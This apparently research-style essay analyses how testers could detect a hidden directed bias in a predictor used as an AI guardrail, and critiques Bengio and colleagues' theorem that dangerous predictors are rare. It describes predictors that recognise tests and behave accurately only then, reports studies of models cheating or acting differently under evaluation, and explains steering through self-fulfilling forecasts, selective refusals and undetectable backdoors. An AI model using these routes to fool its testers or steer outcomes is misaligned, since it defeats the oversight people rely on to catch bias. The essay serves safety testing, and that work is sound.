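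But the 8 million ordinary mistakes go both ways. If they are independent, the number that help the outcome and the number that hurt it will typically differ by around 3,000, while the bias adds 100,000 on one side. A test of 10,000 questions would probably miss a bias that, over 100 million decisions, accounts for most of the net effect of the predictor's errors.

The 0.1% figure applies to a shift spread evenly over every question. A bias that fell mostly on questions near the threshold would flip more decisions for the same divergence, so 0.1% isn't an upper limit. Testers should therefore oversample these questions and analyse them separately.

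### Goals that add up and goals that need a chain

Whether 100,000 flipped decisions matter much depends on the target outcome. Some goals are *additive*, meaning that every flipped decision contributes a little, regardless of the others. If a predictor advises on loans, purchases or job applications, each decision flipped in favor of a company or group of people benefits that company or group. Flipped decisions can also change an outcome that depends on a close total, such as a vote.

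Other goals, such as the twenty-step plan, are *chained*, meaning they succeed only if every answer in a series is wrong. With independent errors and a σ of 0.5, a hidden bias of 0.005 raises the chance that a step passes only from 15.8% to 16.0%, and the chance that all twenty pass stays at around one in ten quadrillion.

The bias doesn't help shorter plans much either. Under the same assumptions, a three-step plan succeeds 39 times in 10,000 attempts without the bias and 41 times with it. Giving the twenty-step plan a 1% chance of success would take a β of 0.91, which a tester with exact references would need only a handful of questions to notice.

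The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues is about chained goals. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would make a specified harmful event too probable, so a slow drift in favour of one company would count only if somebody had specified it as a harm.

So if a predictor can't recognise tests, statistics protects well against chained goals and much less well against additive ones. The protection against chained goals also assumes that the bias is spread over all questions. A random sample would probably miss errors confined to the plan's twenty questions, but a predictor that can recognise those questions might also recognise tests.

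### Predictors that recognise tests

If a predictor answers accurately whenever it detects a test, its deviations during testing are those of an unbiased predictor. The divergence is then zero for every question, so asking more questions doesn't help reveal the bias. The bound still holds, but only for the bias during testing, which now differs from the bias in use.

Current language models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from an evaluation or from real use. Evaluations made up 413 of the records. The *AUROC* is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real case. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the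 newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

A predictor that distinguishes tests from real cases imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.89, could still spoil a test. Suppose its scores for tests and real cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, and it shows a bias of 0.10 only when it classifies a question as real. With a threshold halfway between the two means, it classifies about 81% of questions correctly, so its average bias is 0.081 in use and 0.019 in testing. The tester underestimates the bias by a factor of four and needs about 17 times as many questions to detect it as if the bias in testing were also 0.081. At an AUROC of 0.76, the factor is 2.2 and the tester needs five times as many questions. A predictor that showed bias only when it was confident a question was real would be even harder to catch, but it would also bias fewer real predictions.

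Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures measure what the models can recognise when prompted. They treat this as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Their real cases came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could also distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones using a model's internal activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each of the six models.

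Recognising a test doesn't by itself change an answer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six behaved worse in the tests, though many people would expect the opposite. Infobae's news report on the study, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

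The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to have mattered more. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved its success rate substantially up or down.

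A prompt that describes what will happen to account K after a high or a low estimate makes its purpose fairly easy to guess. The purpose is much harder to guess from ordinary questions whose answers the tester later regresses on s. A predictor might therefore show no bias in the stakes test but some in the regression, even if it recognised both as tests.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a classifier to find signs of test awareness in the activations of three open reasoning models, then edited the weights to strengthen or weaken that awareness. Qwen3-32B originally reasoned about being tested on 22.9% of prompts. Strengthening awareness raised this to 44.7%, and weakening it lowered it to 6.2%. Even the direction of the effect on behaviour varied with the model and the task, so a tester can't apply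 a standard correction for awareness. Stronger awareness made the models carry out more harmful requests in obviously hypothetical settings, while weaker awareness doubled the number that Qwen3 carried out in realistic ones.

The newest models may be more sensitive to being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a two-day experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempted models to cheat. When an added line told the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of its attempts instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes similar evidence from Anthropic's own audits. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2,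 against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much these choices changed or in which direction. A tester would need both to correct an estimate of β.

All these measurements come from chatbots and agents. Nobody has reported similar ones for a predictor trained only to match a posterior. Such a predictor might have no incentive to behave differently during tests, but a tester can't assume that, because the test is supposed to determine whether training has created one.

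In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test can find by querying it. The theorem concerns deliberate tampering and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such behaviour by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that the inputs that trigger the behaviour must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, or accuracy checks would reveal it. Someone who supplied the triggers could therefore use it to serve a chained goal, but it couldn't bias 0.1% of everyday decisions.

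### Defences and their costs

Testers can remove the difference between tests and use by drawing their questions at random from real use. The safest way is to pick the questions after the predictor has answered them. Its answers then can't depend on which questions the tester will pick, however good it is at recognising tests, so the bound applies again.

This has several drawbacks. Somebody may have acted on an answer before the tester examines it. Real questions have no exact references, so the tester must rely on outcomes, slower calculations or other judges, all of which have errors. The tester also can't randomly swap the consequences without affecting real people. And if one query in a thousand is relevant to the suspected outcome, collecting 10,000 relevant ones means sorting through 10 million, many of them private.

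As a compromise, OpenAI has tested models before release by replaying past conversations with the new model in place of the old one, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This avoids most of the cues by which a model could recognise a test. The tester still has to simulate enough conversations and use a sensitive enough method to find misbehaviour in them. OpenAI registered its predictions in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts, according to a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum. Predicting the direction of a large change is much easier than detecting a shift of 0.005, but the method could supply realistic questions for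 a test of β.

Replayed conversations can still contain clues that they are tests. Infobae mentions that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool output. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a conversation affected how real it looked to every judge, even when they regenerated up to nine of the last messages. A test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as one of three methods, alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures.

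Developers could also round every reported probability, for instance to the nearest half unit of log-odds. With 20 possible values, an answer carries at most 4.3 bits, which leaves less room for coded messages to another program. But rounding does little against a directed bias. A shift of 0.005 leaves 99% of the rounded answers unchanged and moves the other 1% by half a unit, so the average shift is still 0.005. The 100,000 flipped decisions come from a guardrail whose output is already limited to two values, permit or block. Rounding also reduces accuracy, by up to 0.25 in log-odds on each answer, and adds noise to the test if the tester sees only the rounded values.

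A safety margin works better here. The margin of 0.75 considered earlier blocked many extra decisions, but a margin only has to cover the bias that testing has not ruled out. If a test of 10,000 questions gives an estimate of zero for β, the 95% upper bound is 0.008. Lowering the threshold by that amount, from 5% to 4.96%, cancels the effect of any smaller bias on harmful steps. The guardrail then blocks about an additional 0.16% of its decisions, or 160,000 in 100 million.

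The margin protects only against underestimates of harm. A biased predictor overestimates the harm of the operators' countermeasures, so a lower threshold blocks even more of them. A margin also doesn't help people who use the estimates to rank options, because they have no threshold to move. Both problems call for finding the bias rather than compensating for it with a margin.

The remaining defence is to keep testing, so that n grows with use. Between updates, a network's β stays fixed while the σ/√n limit keeps falling. The table gives the bias at that limit and how many of 100 million decisions it would flip, with σ still at 0.5.

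| Questions tested | Bias of σ/√n | Decisions flipped in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0005 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00005 | 1,000 |

If testers check every decision, the number of flipped decisions that can stay hidden grows only with the square root of the total number of decisions, as in the square-root law for hidden messages. If they check one in a hundred, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.005 after about 6.2 million decisions, by which point the bias would have flipped about 6,200 of them.

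The table assumes exact references, which are hardest to get during continued testing. Resolved outcomes are the usual substitute, but for events with a 5% probability, a million outcomes provide only about as much information as 12,000 exact references.

More data also can't remove reference errors that correlate with s, and few human judges could show that they are impartial to within 0.005 in log-odds. Long before a tester reaches 100 million questions, the quality of the references will limit the test more than their number.

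## Steering without error, and bias created by selection

The tests so far check a predictor's errors for signs of steering. But a predictor can also steer events with answers that are exactly right, and errors with no direction can favour an outcome once somebody selects among them. Numbers without a named source are invented.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian player at the World Cup who wants to predict the result accurately. He can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A predictor that only answers questions can have a similar effect, because people respond to its answers. The field that studies this takes its name from *Performative Prediction* (2020). A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts.

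Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes q, the probability of a run becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5·(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Publishing 30% makes the probability 24.6%, and publishing 80% makes it 82.1%. The forecast is right only where f(q) = q, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. These values are called *fixed points*. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, a fixed point satisfies

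q = Q(y | x, do(report q))

where "do" means that somebody sets the published answer to q and the predictor then works out what follows.

The fixed point at 60% is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 59%, the probability becomes 58.8%, and repeated corrections lower the forecast to 10%. Starting from 61%, they raise it to 90%. Only these two forecasts last in practice, and both are correct, with a deviation d of zero, because the reference probability has to take the published answer into account. But publishing 90% instead of 10% raises the log-odds of a run by 4.4, almost 900 times the bias of 0.005 that could go undetected in a test of 10,000 questions.

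Stricter accuracy tests don't reveal steering. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, papers by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani proved that calibrated forecasts exist despite this effect. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, and they can also satisfy multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability. Someone who saw only the questions, answers and outcomes might conclude that the predictor had no influence on events.

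Perdomo also proves that these forecasts can be about as uninformative as possible. To adapt his example, suppose a guardrail blocks any procedure whose forecast chance of harm is 5% or more, and a procedure has an 8% chance of causing harm if permitted and none if blocked. A forecast below 5% is then too low, and one of 5% or more is too high, so no single forecast is correct. But a predictor could choose at random, forecasting just under 5% with probability 62.5% and exactly 5% otherwise. Harm would then occur 0.625 × 8% = 5% of the time, matching the average forecast. This predictor passes Perdomo's tests, which can't separate the two forecasts because they require the weight given to an error to change smoothly with the forecast. Yet the guardrail would permit five in eight of the procedures it should block.

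The remedy in this case is to ask how likely harm is *if the guardrail permits the procedure*. The answer is 8%, whatever the guardrail then does. The bank run is harder because readers want to know whether there will be a run, which depends on what they read in the newspaper.

### Who chooses between correct forecasts

Rewarding accuracy can make a forecaster choose a forecast for the wrong reasons. A *proper scoring rule* gives an honest forecast the best expected score if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Average squared error is one such rule. In the bank example, it is 0.09 for the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90%. Publishing 100% makes the run 94.6% likely and lowers the error to 0.054, the lowest possible. This forecast earns the best score, but it is inaccurate and close to the worst for the bank.

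A tester could at least see that error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also consider yes-or-no events whose probability changes linearly with the forecast. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by one, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to five points.

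For yes-or-no events they construct scoring rules that make this gap as small as desired. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. Even where the rules work, they give the best score to either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the forecaster still has a reason to prefer one future to another. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

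Another approach is to stop optimising the choice of fixed point. A developer can hold the event's probability fixed while improving the forecast, see how the probability responds, and repeat. Under suitable conditions this process ends at a fixed point without favouring any particular one. But the result depends on arbitrary details such as the starting forecast, so a developer who starts the bank forecast at 61% instead of 59% has in effect chosen the bank run. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) adds that such methods can settle on the forecast with the largest expected error when the forecast's own effect on events is counted.

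Bengio and colleagues let the ordinary code around the predictor choose which value to publish. The predictor answers a separate question for each value the code might publish, and each question has one correct answer. The code then looks for fixed points and chooses among them by an explicit, audited rule, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If there is no fixed point, the code can publish a value that is close to being one. Consequence-invariance also forbids the predictor from favouring one of two fixed points that are equally probable under the prior.

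This is an improvement because people can read the preference and object to it. But the probabilities of harm still come from the predictor. If they are nearly equal for two fixed points, a small directed bias in them determines which future the code selects.

For questions like this, a tester should measure which fixed point the system chooses as well as how far it deviates. The tester asks for the predicted probability at many possible published values, lists the fixed points, and records which one the system publishes. The lower fixed point should help the target outcome in half of the test questions and hurt it in the other half, so that a system that always picks the lower one helps the outcome exactly half the time. A system choosing at random would pick the helpful fixed point in 30 or more of 40 questions only about once in 900 tests.

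The predicted responses also need checking, because a predictor could hide a fixed point by misstating how readers would react. Each real event shows only how readers responded to the one value that was published, but in an artificial world with simulated readers, the tester knows how they would respond to any value.

### A posterior built to favour an outcome

A predictor can also match its reference perfectly when somebody has built the reference to favour an outcome. In the first section, two theories with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give injury probabilities of 1% and 40%, or about 13% on average. Suppose the prior's designer had quadrupled the odds of the first theory relative to the second. The weights become 0.90 and 0.10, and the posterior probability of injury falls to 4.8%, just under the guardrail's threshold. An exact predictor also gives 4.8%, so its deviation from the reference is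 zero.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a broad prior that favours theories with short descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so it is easy to introduce a factor of four by choosing a language that describes the reassuring theory in two fewer bits. Data can correct the prior if the theories disagree about something in the data, but this correction is weakest where the theories differ only about rare or future harms.

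Selecting the data has a similar effect. If 8 of 100 recorded procedures injured someone and somebody deletes six of those eight records, the recorded injury rate falls from 8% to 2.1% (2 in 94). The formal model of Bengio and colleagues treats the selection of each record as something to explain, so the posterior could in principle allow for deletions. Doing so would require a theory in which somebody deletes such records, and some evidence for that theory.

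Swapping the consequences of an answer can't detect bias here, because the exact posterior doesn't depend on them, whether the prior is neutral or tilted. The symmetry test also fails, because exchanging the target outcome with its counterpart is no longer an allowed relabelling if the prior makes the target more likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence invariance guarantees neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. Their safety case assumes a neutral prior and neutral data and leaves deliberate tampering out of scope, though they think data with such an effect would be hard to select and very unlikely to arise by accident.

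The tester therefore has to examine the reference itself, for example by measuring how far the prior would have to move to change a decision. In the example, the original 13% falls to 5% when the odds between the theories shift by a factor of 3.75. A decision this sensitive depends heavily on a judgement that the data haven't settled, and the guardrail's users should know that.

For a second measurement, another team builds its own prior and dataset without knowing the target outcome. The tester computes both posteriors on problems small enough to solve and regresses the difference in log-odds on the direction variable s. If the difference varies with s, at least one of the references is tilted. Developers should also keep the records they excluded, so that a tester can check whether they excluded evidence against the plan more often than evidence for it. Real outcomes don't depend on anyone's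 prior, but for rare harms they are so noisy that a tester can detect only a large tilt.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Suppose the operators ask about twenty servers. The exact posterior probability of a break-in is 90% for ten of them and 10% for the other ten. If the system answers only the questions about the second ten, all its answers are accurate, but the operators see only the reassuring ones. If they knew the rule, they could read each refusal as a warning, but they probably couldn't if the system also declined many harmless questions.

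Bengio and colleagues' guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it looks riskier than saying nothing. They also measure a system's danger against a baseline of silence, so a system that never answers has zero risk by definition, whatever happens to the servers. They say this assumes silence is the cautious option, and that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Withholding a warning about a break-in is clearly one of those cases.

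Selection can also give the released answers a bias that the network doesn't have. Suppose the network's errors are undirected, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The code around the network compares each answer with a slower, much more accurate one, and releases the network's answer only when its error helps the plan. The released answers then deviate in the plan's favour by 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 on average. A tester who examines only the network will correctly find that β is zero and miss this bias.

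A tester should therefore log every question, including those the system refused to answer, and treat refusal as a result to explain. The direction variable now records whether *releasing* the answer, compared with silence, would help the target outcome. The tester compares refusal rates between questions where releasing the answer would help and questions where it would hurt, matched for reference probability and difficulty. Detecting a difference between refusal rates of 15% and 10% with 80% power takes about 540 questions of each kind.

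Some difference is legitimate, because a guardrail is supposed to refuse dangerous questions. The tester can apply the published rule to the logged harm estimates to find which questions the system should have refused. If the direction variable still predicts the refusals that the rule doesn't explain, something other than the rule is influencing which questions are refused. If the system followed the rule exactly, any bias must come from the rule or from the harm estimates, and the tester can regress those estimates on s in the usual way.

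### The optimizer's curse

In the opposite case, the predictor has no directed bias but appears to have one. An AI agent considers ten ways to carry out a step of its plan and proposes the one with the lowest estimated risk. All ten have a reference probability of 8%, and the predictor's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, so the option with the lowest estimate is the one with the most favourable error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

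For n options, the average understatement of the chosen one is σ times the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws,

n·∫ z·φ(z)·Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below z. For ten options the integral gives 1.54. The table uses a σ of 0.5 and the guardrail's 5% threshold.

| Options | Average understatement | Estimate at that understatement | Chance that at least one option passes |
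|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6.2% | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 4.6% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 3.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 2.4% | over 99.9% |

With ten options, the understatement is 0.77 in log-odds, slightly more than the 0.75 for the predictor that favoured the plan. A tester who looks only at the actions the agent took will find nearly the same pattern in both cases.

The danger is real even though the predictor's errors aren't directed at any outcome. The agent's search creates the bias by selecting among those ordinary errors. Increasing the number of options per step from one to ten raises the twenty-step plan's chance of passing from about one in ten quadrillion to about 2%. Similar options will share some of their errors, which reduces the effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average understatement for ten options falls from 1.54σ to 1.09σ.

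The tester can tell the two causes apart by measuring deviations on all the options the agent considered, or on a random sample of them. The curse then disappears, because the errors on the rejected options balance the error on the chosen one, but a directed bias remains. If the agent kept no record of the rejected options, the tester can vary how many options it may consider. The curse grows with the number of options and vanishes when there is only one, but a directed bias would still appear in that case.

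Running the same network again doesn't correct the estimate, since it will repeat its error. A separately trained network helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first network's. If the two networks' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second estimate of the chosen option is still too low by 0.8 × 1.54σ, or 1.23σ.

Shrinking the estimates toward their average is a better correction when the tester knows how much the true risks vary. If their log-odds are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the best estimate for an option is

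average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − average)

When τ and σ are equal, an option that looks 1.0 below the average is really about 0.5 below it, no matter how many options the agent compared. In the original example τ is zero, so the formula correctly returns 8% for every option.

A guardrail can also lower its threshold as the number of proposals grows. With ten such options, the threshold has to fall from 5% to 2.9% to keep the chance of passing any of them at 16%. The guardrail must then count rejected proposals, and slightly reworded versions as new ones. Otherwise an agent can keep resubmitting the same action until an error lets it through.

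The curse affects the audit too if developers train several networks and deploy the one that looks least biased. Suppose ten networks have the same β, and a 620-question test estimates β for each network with a standard error of 0.02. The lowest estimate will be about 0.03 too low on average, which is a large error when the tolerable limit is 0.05. The developers need to test the chosen network again on fresh questions before they rely on the result.

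## Whether training would produce coordinated errors by chance

Testing can't rule out a very small bias, or one that appears only outside tests. Anyone who relies on a predictor therefore also needs reason to think that training rarely produces a dangerous pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem to support this. Numbers without a named source are again invented.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gave an early version of the argument using the game of Go. Suppose a player has to make about 100 moves, and only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn. A player who moves at random then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio argues that predictors which bias their answers to gain power are exponentially rare in the same way, so training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

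Even if coordinated errors are rare among possible networks, that alone doesn't show that training won't produce them. Accurate predictors are also vanishingly rare among random networks, yet training finds them. Similarly, programs learn to win at Go because they get feedback during training on which games they won. Fornasiere and colleagues identify the same difficulty. They argue that neither the random starting network nor the ideal it is trained toward has goals, so what matters is whether the network acquires a goal during optimisation.

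### A bound with two factors

The theorem sorts predictors into *loss bands*. Predictors in the same band have nearly the same training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. As before, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would make a specified harm more probable than a limit the developers choose.

Among the networks that random initialisation can produce, some fraction of each band is dangerous. The largest such fraction in any band is R_shell. Training may make dangerous networks more common within a band, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so, in any band and at any step. Then

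probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous share of trained networks is at most C_bad times the share at initialisation, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous network is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed this bound however training distributes networks among them. If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and training makes dangerous networks up to 1,000 times as common within a band, the chance of getting one is at most one in a billion.

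Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is algebra once one grants a limit on C_bad. A limit of 1/R_shell would make the bound 100%, which is uninformative, so the bound's usefulness depends entirely on the sizes of the two factors. They acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice. LawZero promises much more in the title of its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

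They argue that R_shell is small because a long harmful plan requires the predictor to give false reassurances on many particular questions while staying accurate enough elsewhere to remain in its band. A great many patterns of error produce the same loss, and few of them put errors on exactly those questions with exactly those signs. If the developers set a stricter limit, more predictors count as dangerous, which usually raises R_shell.

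Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards an answer for its effects, so nothing directs the optimiser toward dangerous networks. The optimiser could still concentrate on them by accident if danger happened to correlate with something it does respond to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. Bengio and colleagues expect any such correlation to be limited, but they state that consequence-invariance doesn't prove this.

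The argument applies to chained goals but not to additive ones. A slight bias in everyday decisions is common, since about half of all networks should be at least slightly biased toward any given outcome by chance.

For readers who doubt the limit on enrichment, the paper gives a simpler result. With unlimited computation, the predictor matches the posterior, so the system is as safe as it would be using the posterior itself. This result needs neither factor, but it describes a computational limit that no deployed network has reached.

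### Ten thousand errors with a common cause

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous networks could be with the mental-health chatbot, where the guardrail has to approve 10,000 dangerous replies. Suppose 1% of the networks in a band would wrongly approve any given reply. If these errors were independent, the fraction approving all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of dangerous networks, regardless of how their errors are related.

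The actual fraction may be nowhere near 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In a simple model of related errors, each network has a general leaning Z toward reassurance on this kind of question, and each question i adds its own part εᵢ. Both are standard normal. The network wrongly approves reply i when

√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·εᵢ > 2.326

which happens 1% of the time, and ρ is the correlation between any two questions. Given Z, the errors are independent, so the probability of N errors out of N is

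∫ φ(z)·Φ((√ρ·z − 2.326)/√(1−ρ))ᴺ dz

where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative probability, as before.

| Correlation ρ | Probability of all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁵⁰² |
| 0.1 | about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| 0.5 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.9 | about 10⁻⁴ |

With a correlation of 0.5, nearly all of the probability of 10,000 errors comes from networks whose general leaning is about seven standard deviations above average. Such a network approves almost everything, so the length of the chain hardly matters. In this model, 20 errors have a probability of about one in 700,000, and going from 20 to 10,000 divides that probability by less than a million. If the errors were independent, the same increase would divide it by 10¹⁹⁹⁶⁰.

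None of this contradicts the theorem, but it changes how small the theorem's other factor, training's enrichment of the dangerous set, must be to keep the bound low. If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, the bound would still be tiny under any plausible enrichment. At an R_shell of 2 × 10⁻¹², an enrichment of a million raises the bound to two in a million. At 10⁻⁴, an enrichment of only 100 raises it to 1%.

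Even the figure of 2 × 10⁻¹² assumes that the normal distribution still holds seven standard deviations from the mean, which nobody has checked for networks. Suppose instead that errors are independent in almost every network, but that one network in a million has missed the whole family of theories under which these conversations do harm, and so approves every reply. The probability of 10,000 errors, or of any larger number in a longer chain, is then one in a million, even though the correlation between any two errors is only about 0.0001.

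### The geometry of a loss band

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument for the rarity. Each predictor is a point in a space with one dimension per question, and each coordinate is the predictor's deviation from the posterior on that question, so the posterior is at the origin. If the loss penalises every squared deviation equally, all predictors with the same loss lie on a sphere around the origin. The number of dimensions d is astronomically large, and a harmful plan depends on only m of them.

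For a random point on the sphere, the plan's questions account for an average share m/d of the total squared deviation. In high dimensions the share is seldom much larger. Suppose the plan needs r times the average share. As long as the plan's questions remain a small part of the total, a standard tail bound gives

fraction of the sphere ≤ exp(−(m/2)·(r − 1 − log r))

Here r is the squared error that the plan needs on its questions, divided by the typical squared error. Each of the twenty steps with a reference of 8% needs an error of about 0.5 to fall below a 5% threshold. This gives the following limits.

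| Typical error | r | Largest fraction of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| 0.25 | 4 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.50 | 1 | no limit |

This supports the paper's claim that accuracy and safety go together. The more accurate a predictor is in general, the more unusual twenty large errors become. In the last row, the plan needs only errors of ordinary size. All twenty must still have the same sign, but a calculation using squared errors can't take that into account.

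The paper's version of this bound reverses the two arguments of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes the bound too strong. For a plan with two questions out of a million and an r of 25, the exact fraction is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but the printed formula puts it below 3 × 10⁻²⁵. The mistake affects only this special case, because the general version assumes that the fraction is small.

A larger worry is that, for a given r, the exponent grows with m and hardly depends on d, whichever order one uses. Bengio and colleagues write the exponent as d times a constant and expect the enormous d to outweigh everything else, but the protection has to come from a large r, which means from accuracy.

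The full bound also allows for three things that make danger more common:

- Many different patterns of error may serve the same harm. A million alternative plans could multiply the fraction by a million.
- Initialisation may favour dangerous patterns compared with a random point on the sphere. It may also disfavour them, since a network whose answers all start near 50% has a long way to go before it gives a false reassurance below 5%.
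- Features that the optimiser responds to may happen to single out dangerous networks.

They expect the allowances for alternative plans and for the optimiser to grow roughly with m, at the same rate as the protection. For the twenty-step plan with a typical error of 0.10, the bound stays below 100% until the three together multiply the dangerous fraction by about 33,000 for every required error. With a typical error of 0.25, a factor of 2.2 per required error is enough to bring the bound to 100%, which makes it useless.

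The sphere is an idealisation, because a real loss doesn't penalise errors on every question equally. If training gives the plan's questions a hundredth of the usual weight, the sphere stretches into an ellipsoid ten times as long in those directions. A predictor with a typical error of 0.10 elsewhere then has a typical error of 1.0 on the plan's questions, twice the error required for the plan, and the bound no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues say that the exponent can collapse if harmful deviations lie along flat directions, where the loss barely changes.

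Their design does require training to give at least a set share of its weight to safety-relevant questions. But that minimum applies to the whole category and doesn't guarantee weight for any particular twenty questions. A plan that involves an unusual laboratory will probably depend on questions that seldom appear in training.

A network also can't change each answer independently, because all its answers depend on the same weights. An update that changes one answer about a laboratory changes thousands of others. The answers may vary in far fewer independent directions than there are questions, and an error along one of those directions will affect many answers at once, as in the model with a shared leaning.

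### What to count

Whether dangerous predictors are rare depends on whether one counts patterns of answers or the rules that produce them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways for 10,000 estimates to be too high or too low, and all the estimates are too low in only one of them, a fraction of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. But the rule "underestimate every rare harm" produces exactly that pattern, and it is among the shortest rules there are.

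Bengio and colleagues can reply that their theorem uses the networks that initialisation produces, rather than counting patterns or rules. The sphere is only a reference point, and the theorem includes an explicit allowance for how far the real distribution departs from it. This answers the objection logically, but nobody has measured the allowance, and it could be very large if short rules are much more common among networks than among patterns.

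A random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one's, so the dangerous fraction in a low-loss band describes an imaginary procedure of drawing random weights repeatedly until a network happens to be accurate. Under a forum post announcing the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter, making a different point, mentions this procedure as something people would not consider safer than ordinary training. If the procedure often produced dangerous networks, R_shell would be large and the theorem would give no reassurance, even if training added no danger of its own.

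The commenter argues that if agency is useful, a system trained without it may need more computation to reach the same ability, and that the extra computation may make an agent more likely to arise. The theorem accounts for longer training only by requiring C_bad to hold at every step, so with longer training the assumption must hold at more steps.

### One goal or one mistake behind every error

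Training might produce an *internal optimiser*, a process inside the network that searches for answers serving some goal of its own. Counting errors separately would then greatly understate the danger, because a single goal could produce all 10,000 errors. A network that predicts people has to represent how they plan and deceive, and a critic in the forum discussion suggests that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply the idea of deception to itself. If it took 40 extra bits to make a network use this knowledge to pursue a goal, the fraction of networks with such a goal would be about 2⁻⁴⁰, or 10⁻¹², regardless of the plan's length.

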